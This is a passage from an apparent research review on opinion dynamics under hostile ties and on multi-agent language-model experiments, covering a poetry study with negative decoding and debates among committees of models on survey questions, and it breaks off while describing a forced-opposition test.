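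Opposing agents can move apart in some networks. If one agent has three foes who are friends with each other, and all four start at 0.4, then by the theorem the lone agent ends up at −0.2 and the others at 0.2 in the long run. With small steps, no agent ever gets further from zero than the most extreme agent was at the start, a limit that does not apply to repelling agents.

### One friendly tie across the camps

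If A1 and B1, which start at 0.5 and 0.1, become friends, the network is no longer balanced. A1's two friends, A2 and B1, are foes.

Under the opposing rule, this one friendship eventually makes the two camps disappear, with all four agents ending at zero. The gap between the camp averages closes slowly and is still about 0.26 after five rounds and 0.17 after ten. The theorems describe long-run behavior, but language-model agents often interact for only a handful of rounds, and in that time an unbalanced group can look much like a balanced one.

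Under the repelling rule, the new tie makes consensus possible. The friendly ties now form a chain from A2 to A1 to B1 to B2 and connect everyone, so there is a critical strength. With friendly ties at 0.1, it is

β* = 0.1 × (2 − √2) / (2 + √2) ≈ 0.017.

The number 2 − √2 measures how strongly the friendly chain pulls the agents together across the split that is hardest to close, and 2 + √2 measures how strongly the three hostile ties push them apart along the same split. Friendly ties must therefore be nearly six times as strong as hostile ones for these agents to reach consensus. At the original hostile strength of 0.1, the agents still diverge.

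Near the critical strength, a group that will eventually diverge can appear to be converging after five rounds. If β is 0.01, the gap falls from 0.4 to about 0.31 after five rounds, and the agents go on to reach a consensus. If β is 0.02, the gap also falls at first, to about 0.37, but then grows without limit. The initial fall occurs because the new friendship pulls A1 and B1 together faster than the hostile ties push the camps apart.

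### Where repulsion stops

Real opinions do not grow without limit, so a model of repulsion needs something to stop them, such as a scale with fixed ends. In *Repulsive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics in Polarized Communities*, Kann and Feng (2023) instead have agents respond only to others whose opinions lie within a certain distance of their own. Hostile neighbours push each other's opinions apart until the gap exceeds that distance. The final opinions can cover a much wider range than the starting ones, but Kann and Feng prove a limit that depends on the number of hostile ties.

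Measures of distance between texts are usually bounded. Cosine similarity, for example, cannot fall below −1, so even if two agents repelled each other perfectly, the measured separation would eventually stop increasing. When measured distance levels off, the agents may have stopped moving apart, or the measure may only have reached its limit.

### Eger's model of in-groups and out-groups

Both hostile rules fix what it means to be against somebody. Steffen Eger, who later co-wrote the experiment with hostile groups of poets, left that open. Eger (2013), in *Opinion dynamics and wisdom under out-group discrimination*, gives each agent an in-group, an out-group and a *deviation function* D, which turns an opponent's opinion into the opinion that the agent would rather hold. The agent loses something for every mismatch. Its payoff for holding opinion b_i is

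−Σ_(j in in-group) w_ij (b_i − b_j)² − Σ_(j in out-group) w_ij (b_i − D(b_j))².

The best it can do is to take a weighted average of its friends' opinions and its foes' converted opinions:

b_i(t + 1) = Σ_(j in in-group) w_ij b_j(t) + Σ_(j in out-group) w_ij D(b_j(t)).

If D(x) = −x, the agent includes the opposite of each foe's opinion in its average, much as under the opposing rule. D could also turn every foe's opinion into the same extreme, or make each opinion more moderate.

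Lasting disagreement depends on what Eger calls neutral opinions. An opinion c is neutral for an agent if the agent's deviation function D leaves it unchanged, so that D(c) = c. The agent then does not move away from c even when a foe holds it. Eger proves that the group can settle on a common opinion only if that opinion is neutral for every agent that gives any weight to its foes. If no such opinion exists, the agents will never reach a consensus, wherever they start. The result assumes that each agent uses one continuous deviation function for all its foes. Under D(x) = −x, zero is neutral for every agent, so opposing agents can still agree on zero.

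Suppose agents P and Q are foes. Each gives a weight of 0.8 to its own opinion and 0.2 to the other's. P treats anything Q says as a reason to move towards 1, and Q treats anything P says as a reason to move towards −1. Both start at 0.25, in agreement. After one round, P is at 0.40 and Q is at 0.00. After two rounds, they are at 0.52 and −0.20, and in the long run they approach 1 and −1.

In this example, the hostile agents P and Q start at the same position and move apart because each follows a fixed direction. P would have followed exactly the same path whatever Q said. Two language-model agents with permanently opposite assignments could move apart in the same way. To test whether they were reacting to each other, a researcher would have to replace one agent's messages with unrelated text and see whether the other still moved as far.

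Fixed directions also allow more than two camps. In one of Eger's examples, three groups always deviate to the left, the middle and the right respectively, and their positions are stable. Under the opposing rule, however, three mutually hostile camps contain groups of three mutual foes, which make the network unbalanced, so everyone's opinion drifts to zero.

Agents that oppose each other can still agree in every round. Suppose three agents oppose each other with D(x) = −x, which reverses the sign of an opinion, and give no weight to their own last opinion. If all three start at 0.5, they all jump to −0.5, then back to 0.5, and keep alternating. This happens because they move all the way at once, whereas Shi and colleagues let their agents take only small steps. Agents that rewrite a whole draft in each round may behave more like the ones that jump.

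### Choosing an answer instead of a number

The finding that a single friendship between two opposing camps can dissolve them seems inconsistent with real politics, where parties survive even though people have friends on the other side. Eger thinks the result comes from treating opinions as numbers that agents can average. He also models agents that choose from a fixed set of options by a weighted vote, counting their friends' choices as they are and their foes' choices in reverse.

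In the earlier example of four agents with a friendship between A1 and B1, camp A now says yes and camp B says no. Each agent gives equal weight to the other three. A1's friends A2 and B1 say yes and no respectively, and A1 counts its foe B2's no as a yes. That makes two votes to one for yes, so A1 doesn't change its answer. B1 stays with no by the same margin. All the votes that A2 and B2 count support their current answers, so they don't change either, and the camps are stable.

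Agents that choose between stances should therefore stay in their camps more firmly than agents that can adjust their positions by degrees. Lasting disagreement also requires stronger hostility when agents choose between stances. If the only options are yes and no, lasting disagreement is certain when at least one agent gives more than half of its weight to its out-group. In the averaging version, any weight on the out-group is enough.

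### Accuracy

Opposition can lead agents that start with the correct answer to a wrong one. Suppose the true value is 0.4, and all four agents in the original balanced network start there. The opposing rule moves each agent towards −0.4 whenever a foe says 0.4. The two camps' starting values have equal sums, so the formula puts all four agents at zero, which is wrong.

Eger concludes that if agents split into camps with different opinions, at most one camp can be right. He suspects that usually neither is, because each camp's final position depends on the other's. The closer an out-group is to the truth, the more opposing it reduces an agent's accuracy. Opposition can help only when the out-group is wrong, and an agent that already knew it was wrong would have less need of the others' opinions.

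Opposition can make agents less accurate only when the question has a correct answer. Poetry has no correct answer, so two groups of poets that move away from each other's style don't become less accurate, though they may move away from good poems.

### Do people move away from those they dislike?

All these models assume that hostility makes an agent move away. For people, the evidence is surprisingly weak.

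In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016), Takács, Flache and Mäs used two laboratory experiments at the University of Groningen to test the assumption that people move away from opinions very different from their own. In the first, 89 students gave their opinions on 31 issues on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then showed each student one other person's opinion on one issue and asked for the student's opinion again, repeating this several times with new issues and new people. On average, students moved towards the opinion they saw, and the greater the distance, the further they moved. According to the fitted curve, a student who was 50 points away moved about 10 points closer.

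The second experiment added a disliking condition, in which students learned of any unfriendly behaviour by their partner, such as betraying them in a game or sending them an insulting message, before seeing the partner's opinion. After seeing the opinion, 8.7% of these students moved away from it, compared with 7.4% in the control condition. About a third moved towards it in both conditions, and most of the rest did not move. After partners exchanged persuasive messages, the share who moved closer rose to about 54% in both conditions, while the share who moved away stayed below 10%.

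The manipulation was mild, however. After seeing the opinion, students in the disliking condition rated their partners' likeability at an average of 56.6 out of 100, compared with 60.2 in the control condition. Both averages are on the "liking" side of the scale, and Takács and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the students really disliked anybody.

Eger, responding to an earlier version of the study, made a different objection. His model is about groups, but the experiments deliberately left out group identity. In earlier experiments with groups, people had moved away from an out-group, but they had also seen more extreme opinions from their own in-group, so they might have been moving toward the in-group rather than away from the out-group. Removing the groups solved that problem, but it also removed what may be the main cause of repulsion. Takács and colleagues concede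 this and recommend experiments that include group identity. The same ambiguity can arise in a signed network of language models, where each agent may have both a friend to follow and a foe to avoid.

In *Polarization on Social Media*, Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024) later recruited participants through Facebook and showed them arguments from different ideological positions. People mostly moved towards the arguments, and more so when they saw the source as ideologically similar. The study found weak evidence of repulsion, or movement away from the arguments, but only when the disagreement was very large. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) adds that this happened only when strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference.

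The broadest check is *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, in which Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) refitted 15 datasets on people, including the Groningen experiments, votes in the US Congress, arguments on Reddit and trades in a prediction market. In every dataset, the fitted influence was attractive at every level of disagreement in the data. But their model assumes that everyone responds to a given amount of disagreement in the same way, so it could not have detected repulsion between particular groups. They note that Liu and Srivastava did find repulsion in the US Senate, using a network based on seating and shared committees, whereas their own network linked senators who co-sponsored bills.

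Thompson and colleagues also explain how data can seem to show repulsion when there is none. Suppose a person at 50 has one neighbour at 60 and another at 20. She pays attention only to the neighbour at 60 and moves to 55. A researcher who compares her with her neighbours' average, 40, will record a move away from them, although she moved toward one of them. Researchers who compare a language-model agent with the average of an out-group could make the same error.

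These findings don't show how an agent behaves when its prompt orders it to move away. The students in Groningen had no such order, and a designer can make one as strong as the wording allows. The human evidence is more relevant to agents that are only told they dislike someone, because people wrote their training text, and these findings suggest that people seldom change their opinions in response to dislike. Two camps can also grow apart without repelling each other. *Opinion dynamics* describes an experiment by Mäs and Flache in which an exchange of arguments was enough to explain polarisation. People who already lean the same way can give each other new reasons to lean further, and simulated populations of language-model agents could split in the same way.

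## Does built-in opposition make agents write differently?

A designer can make an agent oppose others by telling it in the prompt to write differently from them, or by changing the calculation that chooses its words. Zhang and Eger tried both in their poetry experiment. When they changed the calculation, two groups of agents grew less alike. When they relied on instructions, the agents used a wider range of words than agents told only to imitate each other, but the two groups grew more alike over time. Newer models have replaced the ones they used (GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), so the results are partly out of date, though later studies help to explain some of them.

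Zhang and Eger wanted more variety because computer-generated poetry has so little. *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation* (Chen, Gröner and colleagues, 2024) found that poetry systems often produce poems that rhyme too little, are too similar in meaning and don't match the range of lengths in human poems.

### Four poets in a loop

The network is the same as in the previous section's four-agent example, with two friends in each group and hostile ties between the groups. In the main version of the experiment, each poet was a copy of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Zhang and Eger first trained the model on about 123,000 four-line passages from human poems. They then trained four copies further, each on a different random selection of 7,500 passages. The four poets differed slightly as a result, but the differences between group A and group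 B were due only to chance.

The agents then went through four iterations, each with two phases. In the first phase, every agent wrote 400 poems. In the second, each agent trained on its own poems and its friend's from the current iteration, along with those from the previous one to keep it from forgetting what it had learned. This was ordinary training, which raises the probability that the model gives to the words in the poems it trains on. No agent trained on its foes' poems, so opposition came in only during the writing phase.

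### Negative decoding

Before a language model writes a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each score and divides the result by the total. In negative decoding, the program also runs the foe's model on the same unfinished poem and uses its scores to adjust the agent's:

adjusted score = own score + α × (friends' average score − foes' average score).

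The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. If no friend takes part, the agent's own score takes the place of the friends' average. With one foe, the formula becomes

adjusted score = own score − α × (foe's score − own score),

which has the form of the repelling rule, applied to word scores instead of opinions.

Suppose the next word can only be *gull* or *ice*. The agent scores them 2 and 1, its foe scores them 2 and 0, and α is 2. The adjusted score for *gull* is 2 − 2 × (2 − 2) = 2, and for *ice* it is 1 − 2 × (0 − 1) = 3. The probability that the agent writes *gull* falls from 73% to 27%.

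The agent and its foe gave *gull* the same score, so the fall comes from their different scores for *ice*. The foe scored *gull* two points above *ice*, while the agent scored it only one point above. If the foe had given *gull* 2 and *ice* 1.5, its gap would have been smaller than the agent's, and the agent's probability of writing *gull* would have risen to 88%. Negative decoding exaggerates the differences between two models, even if that means using the foe's highest-scoring word more often. If the two models give identical scores, it changes nothing.

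It can also produce words that neither model would normally write. Suppose the agent scores a misspelling at −5 and the foe scores it at −9. The adjusted score is 3, one point above *gull*. Before the adjustment, the agent would have chosen *gull* over the misspelling more than 99.9% of the time.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *DExperts* to stop models from writing toxic text. They adjusted the main model's score for each word by adding the score from a model trained on harmless comments and subtracting the score from a model trained on toxic ones. To avoid implausible words, they first discarded every word to which the main model gave a low probability. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 52.0% to 12.8%, with little loss of fluency and almost none of diversity.

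They also tried subtracting the toxic model's scores without adding the harmless model's, which is the same calculation as negative decoding with one foe. The chance of a toxic text was 19.1%, but the writing got worse. Its perplexity, which is higher when another model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from about 25 to 52. Distinct-2 fell from 0.85 to 0.80, so moving away from one fixed model made the text slightly less varied. In the poetry experiment, the foes were other poets whose writing changed from one iteration to the next, so the effect on variety could have been quite different.

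### Diversity and novelty

Opposition made the GPT-2 poets more diverse than training without it, but on average no more diverse than they had been at the start. Zhang and Eger had two baselines: the four agents before they interacted, and a run with α set to zero, in which the agents trained on their own and their friends' poems but did not oppose anyone. Distinct-1, the share of different words, was 0.171 at the start. Averaged over the four iterations, it was 0.120 without opposition and 0.167 with α at 2, so opposition prevented nearly all of the loss. It prevented less than half of the loss in distinct-2, the same measure for pairs of words, which was 0.785 at the start, 0.665 without opposition and 0.713 with it.

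Novelty rose above its starting level only with opposition. Novelty-1, the share of words that do not occur in the training set, was 0.061 at the start. It averaged 0.092 with opposition and 0.035 without it.

Zhang and Eger later ran both conditions three more times from the same starting agents. The averages of these runs show how the scores changed over time:

| Iteration | Distinct-1, no opposition | Distinct-1, opposition | Novelty-1, no opposition | Novelty-1, opposition |
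|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.147 | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.162 | 0.032 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.118 | 0.175 | 0.034 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.172 | 0.034 | 0.126 |

Zhang and Eger report in their abstract that diversity increased by 3.0 to 3.7 percentage points and novelty by 5.6 to 11.3 points. These are the largest increases between the first and fourth iterations. The table shows that diversity had already dropped when the first iteration was measured, so most of its later increase was a recovery. Novelty was still growing when the experiment ended.

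A higher novelty score is not necessarily an improvement, because the score counts misspellings as new words. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) searched 1.1 million poems by newer models for words that only one family of models used. They found "unwavsystem" and "donsystem", apparently because a model had written "system" where an apostrophe belonged. Negative decoding could easily make such errors more common, for the reason given above.

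Distinct-1 rose as the strength of opposition, α, increased from 0 to 2, but fell back to 0.154 at 2.5. Novelty-1 kept rising, to 0.105, so the poets used more words from outside the training set at 2.5 than at 2, but also repeated themselves more.

Opposition helped when the word calculation used two or four agents, but hardly at all when it used three. The results above come from calculations with two agents, the writer and one foe. With all four agents, distinct-1 was 0.171 and novelty-1 rose to 0.161, the highest in the experiment. With three, the scores were 0.123 and 0.037, almost the same as with no opposition. In their 2024 preprint, Zhang and Eger concluded that an even number of agents can improve the results, but they dropped this from the summary in the journal version. Nothing in the formula explains why three agents should lose the benefit. They ran this setting only once, but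 chance is an unlikely explanation because the repeated GPT-2 runs differed by only about a percentage point. The cause is more likely something in the way the program combined three agents, and until somebody finds it, the result for four agents is hard to interpret too.

### Did the groups move apart?

Zhang and Eger compared the embeddings of poems from the same iteration to see whether the groups were diverging. The similarity between groups fell by 8.8 percentage points with opposition and by 4.1 points without it, so nearly half the divergence did not require opposition. Each pair of friends trained only on its own poems, which was enough to make the two pairs diverge.

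With α at 2 and one foe in the calculation, similarity between the groups fell by 9.0 points while similarity within them rose by 2.8. With all four agents in the calculation, similarity between the groups fell by 11.0 points and similarity within them rose by 2.2. As the groups moved apart, each became more uniform, which partly offset the gain in variety between them.

The two groups also differed in vocabulary. More than 26% of group A's poems contained archaic forms such as *thy* and *seekest*, compared with 10% of group B's. Group A's share stayed steady over the iterations, while group B's fell by nearly six points. A late poem from group A has the line "For thou art a child of my breast". Group A also used *mind*, *nature* and *friend* more often, while group B favored *god*, *sea* and *sky*. Nobody had told either group to write in an archaic or a modern style. The difference probably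 began by chance, with the random selection of starting passages, and a different selection might have given the groups other styles or separated them less. The repeated runs do not test this, because they all began with the same four agents.

Part of the divergence is built in, because the formula lowers the scores of words the foe favours. Zhang and Eger measured poems written with this adjustment switched on, so their figures do not show how different the agents would be without it. A simple test would be to switch it off after the fourth iteration, by setting α to zero, and compare the groups again. But the formula cannot explain all of the divergence, which grew while α stayed the same. The growth must have come from training. The agents learned from poems that the adjustment had already pushed apart, and the adjustment then exaggerated the larger difference.

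Other methods of training support this explanation. In one, Zhang and Eger used a contrastive loss, a quantity that training tries to reduce. If s₊ is the similarity between an agent's poem and a friend's, and s₋ is its similarity to a foe's, the loss for that one comparison is

−log( e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ)) ),

where τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the result. The loss falls if the agent's poem becomes more like the friend's or less like the foe's. (The full version compares each poem with a whole batch.) In another method, the agents trained on poems from both groups, with a label on each poem to mark it as a friend's or a foe's.

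Neither the contrastive loss nor labelled training separated the groups at all, even though both use the foes' poems as examples of what to avoid and negative decoding was still on at full strength. Combining the contrastive loss with ordinary training did not separate them either. Zhang and Eger suspect that the randomly chosen groups were too alike at the start to give the agents a useful contrast. It may also matter that the contrastive loss acts on the model's internal representation of a whole poem, which need not change how the model writes the next one. Labelled training has a more obvious drawback, since the agents practise writing their foes' poems. Negative decoding separated the groups only when the agents trained in the ordinary way on their own group's poems.

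### What happened to the quality of the poems?

Two native English speakers with backgrounds in literature and poetry rated 32 of the GPT-2 poems, and GPT-4o-mini rated 640. They scored each poem out of 5 for fluency, coherence, meaningfulness and "poeticness", or how far it had the features of a poem. The average scores over the four iterations were:

| | Model judge, no opposition | Model judge, opposition | People, no opposition | People, opposition |
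|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Coherence | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Meaningfulness | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Poeticness | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Zhang and Eger stress that quality stayed stable over the iterations, which is broadly correct. But the model judge gave the opposing poets lower scores than the poets without opposition on all four qualities in every iteration. The gap widened because the poets without opposition improved. For meaningfulness, it grew from 0.08 points in the first iteration to 0.53 in the fourth.

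The human ratings match the model judge's on fluency but not on coherence, where people rated the opposing poets slightly higher. The 32 poems were spread over two conditions and four iterations, so each human score is based on about four poems, too few to settle small differences. The two raters agreed only moderately (their correlation was 0.38 for poeticness and 0.58 for coherence). The loss of fluency is the most convincing result, because the people and the model judge found a gap of the same size, and Liu, Sap and colleagues had seen fluency fall when they used the method with a single foe.

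### Agents that only receive instructions

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 poets had no extra training, and the program did not adjust their word scores, so the opposition came only from the prompt. One version, joint prompting, showed the agent a friend's poem and a foe's poem together and told it to write like the friend and unlike the foe. Zhang and Eger worried that telling the model to avoid the foe's poem might instead pull its output toward that poem.

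They therefore also tried chain prompting, in which the agent first read only the friend's poem and wrote something similar. It then read the foe's poem alongside its own draft and was told to rewrite the draft "to be as dissimilar to your foe B as possible". The prompts suggested working on topics, meaning, emotions and imagery, and poems had to stay under 100 words.

Telling a model not to use a word sometimes makes it more likely to use that word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer to the model Qwen2.5-7B and told it not to use that word. The model broke the ban in 5% of attempts when it had less than a 20% chance of giving the word without the ban, and in 44% when that chance was at least 80%. In 27% of the questions where the ban failed, naming the word had made the model more likely to use it. More often, the ban lowered the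 probability but not by enough.

Avoiding a foe's poem is a much vaguer task than avoiding a single word, but if the same pattern holds, the poetic phrases a model uses most often would be the hardest to suppress. Chain prompting does not remove the unwanted example either, because the agent still reads the foe's poem before rewriting its own.

For GPT-4, Zhang and Eger compared four sets of instructions:

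| Instructions | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a friend | 0.286 | 0.598 |
| Differ from a foe | 0.313 | 0.653 |
| Both in one prompt | 0.336 | 0.817 |
| Both in sequence | 0.404 | 0.876 |

A foe alone raised distinct-2 by 5.5 percentage points over a friend alone. Using both raised it by 22 to 28 points. Adding a friend to imitate therefore increased variety far more than replacing the friend with a foe, though it should have reduced variety if hostility were the main source. One possible reason is that an agent with both a friend and a foe reads two poems, and so has more material to react to. Zhang and Eger did not test agents with two friends, or with a friend and an unrelated poem, which would have separated the effect of hostility from that of extra reading.

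Chain prompting scored highest, but it has every agent write a poem and then rewrite it, while joint prompting has each agent write only once. Some of the difference between 0.817 and 0.876 may come from the second draft. The experiment lacks a control in which agents get a neutral request to rewrite the poem, with no mention of a foe, similar to the debate studies that had agents reconsider alone.

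Distinct scores also depend on length, as Liu, Sabour and colleagues confirmed in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022). If rewriting shortened the poems, it would have raised their scores even if the vocabulary was no richer.

The prompted results are also less stable than they seem. Zhang and Eger ran one of these settings, GPT-3.5 with chain prompting, three times. The average distinct-1 was 0.322, and the runs varied by less than a percentage point. But the score in the main results is 0.352, and that three-point gap is larger than the 2.7-point difference between foe and friend in the GPT-4 table. Zhang and Eger do not report repeated runs for GPT-4. The larger differences in distinct-2 are probably reliable.

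### Why the prompted groups became more alike

In most prompted settings, diversity rose between the first and second iterations and then declined. Similarity in meaning increased both between and within the groups. The groups were furthest apart in the first iteration, the opposite of what the instructions were meant to produce. By the later iterations, both were writing rhymed poems about moonlight and shadows, with openings such as "Beneath" and "Lost in".

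Zhang and Eger thought the random starting poems might have been too similar, so they ran GPT-3.5 again, starting one group from poems by Edgar Allan Poe and the other from poems by schoolchildren under 12, including one that begins "Roses are red, violets are blue. I love the zoo." After one iteration, the second group still sounded a little like children, with a poem about a butterfly landing on somebody's hand. By the fourth, it was writing "Beneath the starlit sky, a solitary figure stands". Diversity and similarity changed in nearly the same way as before.

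Zhang and Eger conclude that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tend to ignore their assigned roles and rely on what they learned in training. Matthews and Hamilton's collection suggests that such habits are strong in newer models too. They had 16 models from 2024 and 2025 write poems on 248 subjects in 15 forms, with no interaction between models. Every model used the word *light* in more than 40% of its poems. Six of the most common three-word openings began with "beneath the", and the Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

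The models were capable of more variety than this. Each rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes they used. In a much smaller collection of published human poems, the figure was 12%. Matthews and Hamilton therefore call the models "lazy".

Agents can follow an order to be different and still converge, as the harbour poets would if both chose the same summer beach. One reason is that a prompted poet moves away from its foe's poem from the previous iteration, probably towards the subjects its model produces most often, and its foe runs the same model. Negative decoding makes convergence less likely because it uses the foe's current word scores at every step. Once two agents score *moonlight* differently, the formula widens the difference.

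The GPT-2 and GPT-4 experiments differ in too many ways to show which method works better. Park, Yang and Jung (2025), in *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation*, made a fairer comparison using a related method. They had models such as Mistral 7B write 15 stories from the same idea. In one condition, the model read its earlier stories and was instructed to write one unlike them. In the other, the program lowered the score of any word that would make the new story more like an earlier one.

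On one set of story ideas, the average similarity between Mistral's stories was 0.28 with adjusted word scores and at least 0.47 with instructions, whichever standard sampling method Park and colleagues used. Human readers saw a smaller difference, rating the adjusted stories 3.48 out of 5 for diversity and the best of the instructed ones 3.38. They also found the language of the adjusted stories less sound, at 3.06 compared with 3.94. The study had one model avoid its own earlier work, so it did not test agents that cooperate or oppose each other. It does support the view that adjusting word scores changes the text more than instructions do, and makes it less fluent.

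### Mixing models

Zhang and Eger also gave the groups different models, using joint prompting. Distinct-1 was 0.336 with GPT-4 alone, 0.321 with GPT-3.5 alone, and 0.413 with GPT-4 in group A and GPT-3.5 in group B, so the mixture was more diverse by this measure than either model alone. Distinct-2 hardly changed between the all-GPT-4 setup (0.817) and the mixture (0.814). Adding a Llama 3 model raised distinct-1 to 0.511 and distinct-2 to 0.887, but there was no all-Llama group for comparison, so this gain may simply reflect an unusual vocabulary in that model.

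Mixing models raised distinct-1 more than adding a foe did. Adding a foe to a friend in the same prompt had raised the score by 5.0 percentage points, while replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in one group raised it by 7.7, probably because each model favours different words. In Matthews and Hamilton's collection, the Gemma 3 models used *plea* in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%. Models with different habits add variety to a collection even if they don't respond to each other's poems. However, Zhang and Eger kept the hostile instructions in every mixed group, so it is unclear whether mixing models would have had the same effect without them.

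### No comparison with debate

In their preprint, Zhang and Eger call debates "weak forms of opposition", but they never had the poets debate. In the condition closest to debate, GPT-4 agents had only a friend and were instructed to imitate, whereas debaters criticise another's draft and defend their own. The study therefore shows that opposition can produce more varied wording than imitation, but not that it produces more than debate.

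Debate might have rivalled hostility as a source of divergence. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model write short science-fiction stories and measured how far each was from the closest passage in about a thousand classic novels. On a scale where 0 means an identical meaning, stories by a single agent scored 0.345 and stories that came out of a debate scored 0.424. These scores don't measure how much the agents differed from each other, and none of the agents were hostile. A direct comparison of debate and hostility would need the same poets, the same starting drafts and the same number of rewrites, and would change only whether the poets criticise each other's work or try to write differently from it.

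## When agents are told to disagree, do their positions move apart?

Agents told to write poems unlike each other's have no answer to defend, so they can diverge only in their writing. When agents discuss a question with a fixed list of answers, researchers can also check whether telling them to disagree leads them to choose different answers. In experiments from 2026, this instruction greatly changed what agents wrote to each other but had very little effect on their answers. In longer conversations, several models drifted towards the middle even though they had been assigned opposite views at the start.

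### Hostile replies and unchanged answers

Qian ran the most detailed test, giving committees of two or three agents 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. The questions included whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl and whether Ukraine should join NATO. Some committees consisted of copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Others combined three models from the GPT-5.6 family, or models from three different companies (Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling).

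Each member first answered alone, choosing an option and writing a paragraph to defend it. The members then replied to each other, for four turns in pairs and five in committees of three. With each reply, a member also recorded how far it agreed with the message it was answering, which option it now preferred, and why. The other members saw only the reply.

For each turn, the program added a friendly instruction, a hostile one or neither. The friendly instruction was to look for common ground. The hostile one was to "stress-test every position, including your own" and to agree only if convinced after trying hard to refute the other side. This is milder than the hostility between the two groups of poets, because the agent doesn't have to dislike anybody or move away from anything.

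Qian then measured five things: the agreement a member reported, the agreement its text expressed, changes of answer after each turn, changes in the probabilities behind the answer, and the difference between a member's first and last answers. The instructions had a large effect on the first. These are the shares of replies in the two-member debates:

| Members | Friendly: strongly agree | Hostile: strongly agree | Hostile: leaning agree | Hostile: leaning disagree |
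|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 16.7% | 71.3% | 12.0% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 19.3% | 57.7% | 23.0% |
| Three companies | 70.7% | 9.7% | 46.0% | 43.7% |

With the committees of three included, members reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. Members also agreed by default, reporting strong agreement in 64.7% to 92.4% of replies when given no tone instruction. Even under hostile instructions, copies of the same model mostly agreed with qualifications. Members chose "strongly disagree" for only 9 of 7,797 replies.

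The labels broadly matched what the agents wrote. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a judge model from another company, read a sample of the replies without seeing the labels or the tone instructions, and chose the same label 81.8% to 92.2% of the time. It read 19% to 28% of the "leaning agree" replies as strong agreement, so some of those replies expressed weaker reservations than the label suggests.

Members rarely changed their answers. A member's final choice matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the committee. Debates among three members were longer and exposed each member to two others, but they produced no more change than debates in pairs.

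One exchange on the university question shows how agents can argue without changing their positions. Terra and Inkling both had hostile instructions, and both had chosen "completely disagree". Terra attacked two of Inkling's reasons, that university is equally important for everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Terra still labelled its reply "strongly agree" because it accepted Inkling's conclusion. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its paragraph, but still chose "completely disagree".

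Members that changed their option had usually just conceded a point. In the pairs from three companies, 20 sampled members reported strong agreement with a reply that had pushed back against them, and 55% of them changed their option. In the other two kinds of pair, all 35 such members did. Members that answered pushback with more disagreement changed their option at most 3.1% of the time. In one example of a concession, Terra first answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling argued that people ordinarily read the survey question as asking whether same-sex relationships are legitimate, and Terra switched to Inkling's answer, "morally acceptable".

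### Why the answers were so stable

Word probabilities are available for Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, so Qian could look for movement too small to change an answer. Neither model was close to switching options. Qwen gave the option it already held an average probability of 92.1% before one turn and 95.5% before its next. Inkling's figures were 96.3% and 96.9%.

Both models gave their answers much higher probabilities after stating them. Qwen gave its eventual answer a probability of 45.9% when it had seen only the question, and 93.0% once that answer was part of the history. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. The models reasoned before they answered but not before these measurements, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, much of the stability seems to come from an agent reading its own stated answer and keeping it.

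The prompt may also have helped, because it included an instruction that members could keep their position and shouldn't change it merely because they had to report it. The debates over factual questions described earlier had no such instruction, and most of those groups became unanimous.

Opposition did weaken some agents' support for their own reasons. Qian showed each model the paragraph it had written and asked how far it still agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The model answered once after reading the other member's argument and once after reading filler of about the same length, a sentence about a moderator noting the time. When both members had been disagreeing, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's averages hardly differed (6.97 and 6.84). An agent can thus agree less with its own argument without giving up its conclusion.

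### Standing still

An agent that keeps its answer has neither converged nor diverged. Suppose two agents answer on a four-point scale and neither changes its answer. If both start at 4, the distance between them stays at zero. If one starts at 2 and the other at 4, the distance stays at two. Group divergence requires the distance to grow, so at least one agent has to move away from the other.

Qian's rates of change don't show whether agents moved closer together or further apart. Terra's move to "morally acceptable" counts as a change, but it brought two agents together. To find divergence, a researcher would need to compare the distance between agents before and after the debate. With so few changes, the average distance can't have grown much in either case.

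The high rate of agreement without any tone instruction suggests that many pairs began on the same side. Hostile instructions could make those pairs diverge only by getting a member to abandon the shared answer, which rarely happened. In pairs of identical models, strong agreement in the replies fell from 92.3% under friendly instructions to 16.7% under hostile ones, which a reader who didn't check the answers could easily mistake for a split in positions.

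### Opposition by order and sincere dissent

The hostile instruction still allowed each agent to agree, so Qian also tested a stricter instruction. In 300 cases with pairs of agents from different companies, the program restarted a finished debate from a chosen turn and privately instructed the agent about to reply to oppose the central conclusion of the previous message. The other agent, which did not see this instruction, then replied once, and the debate ended.

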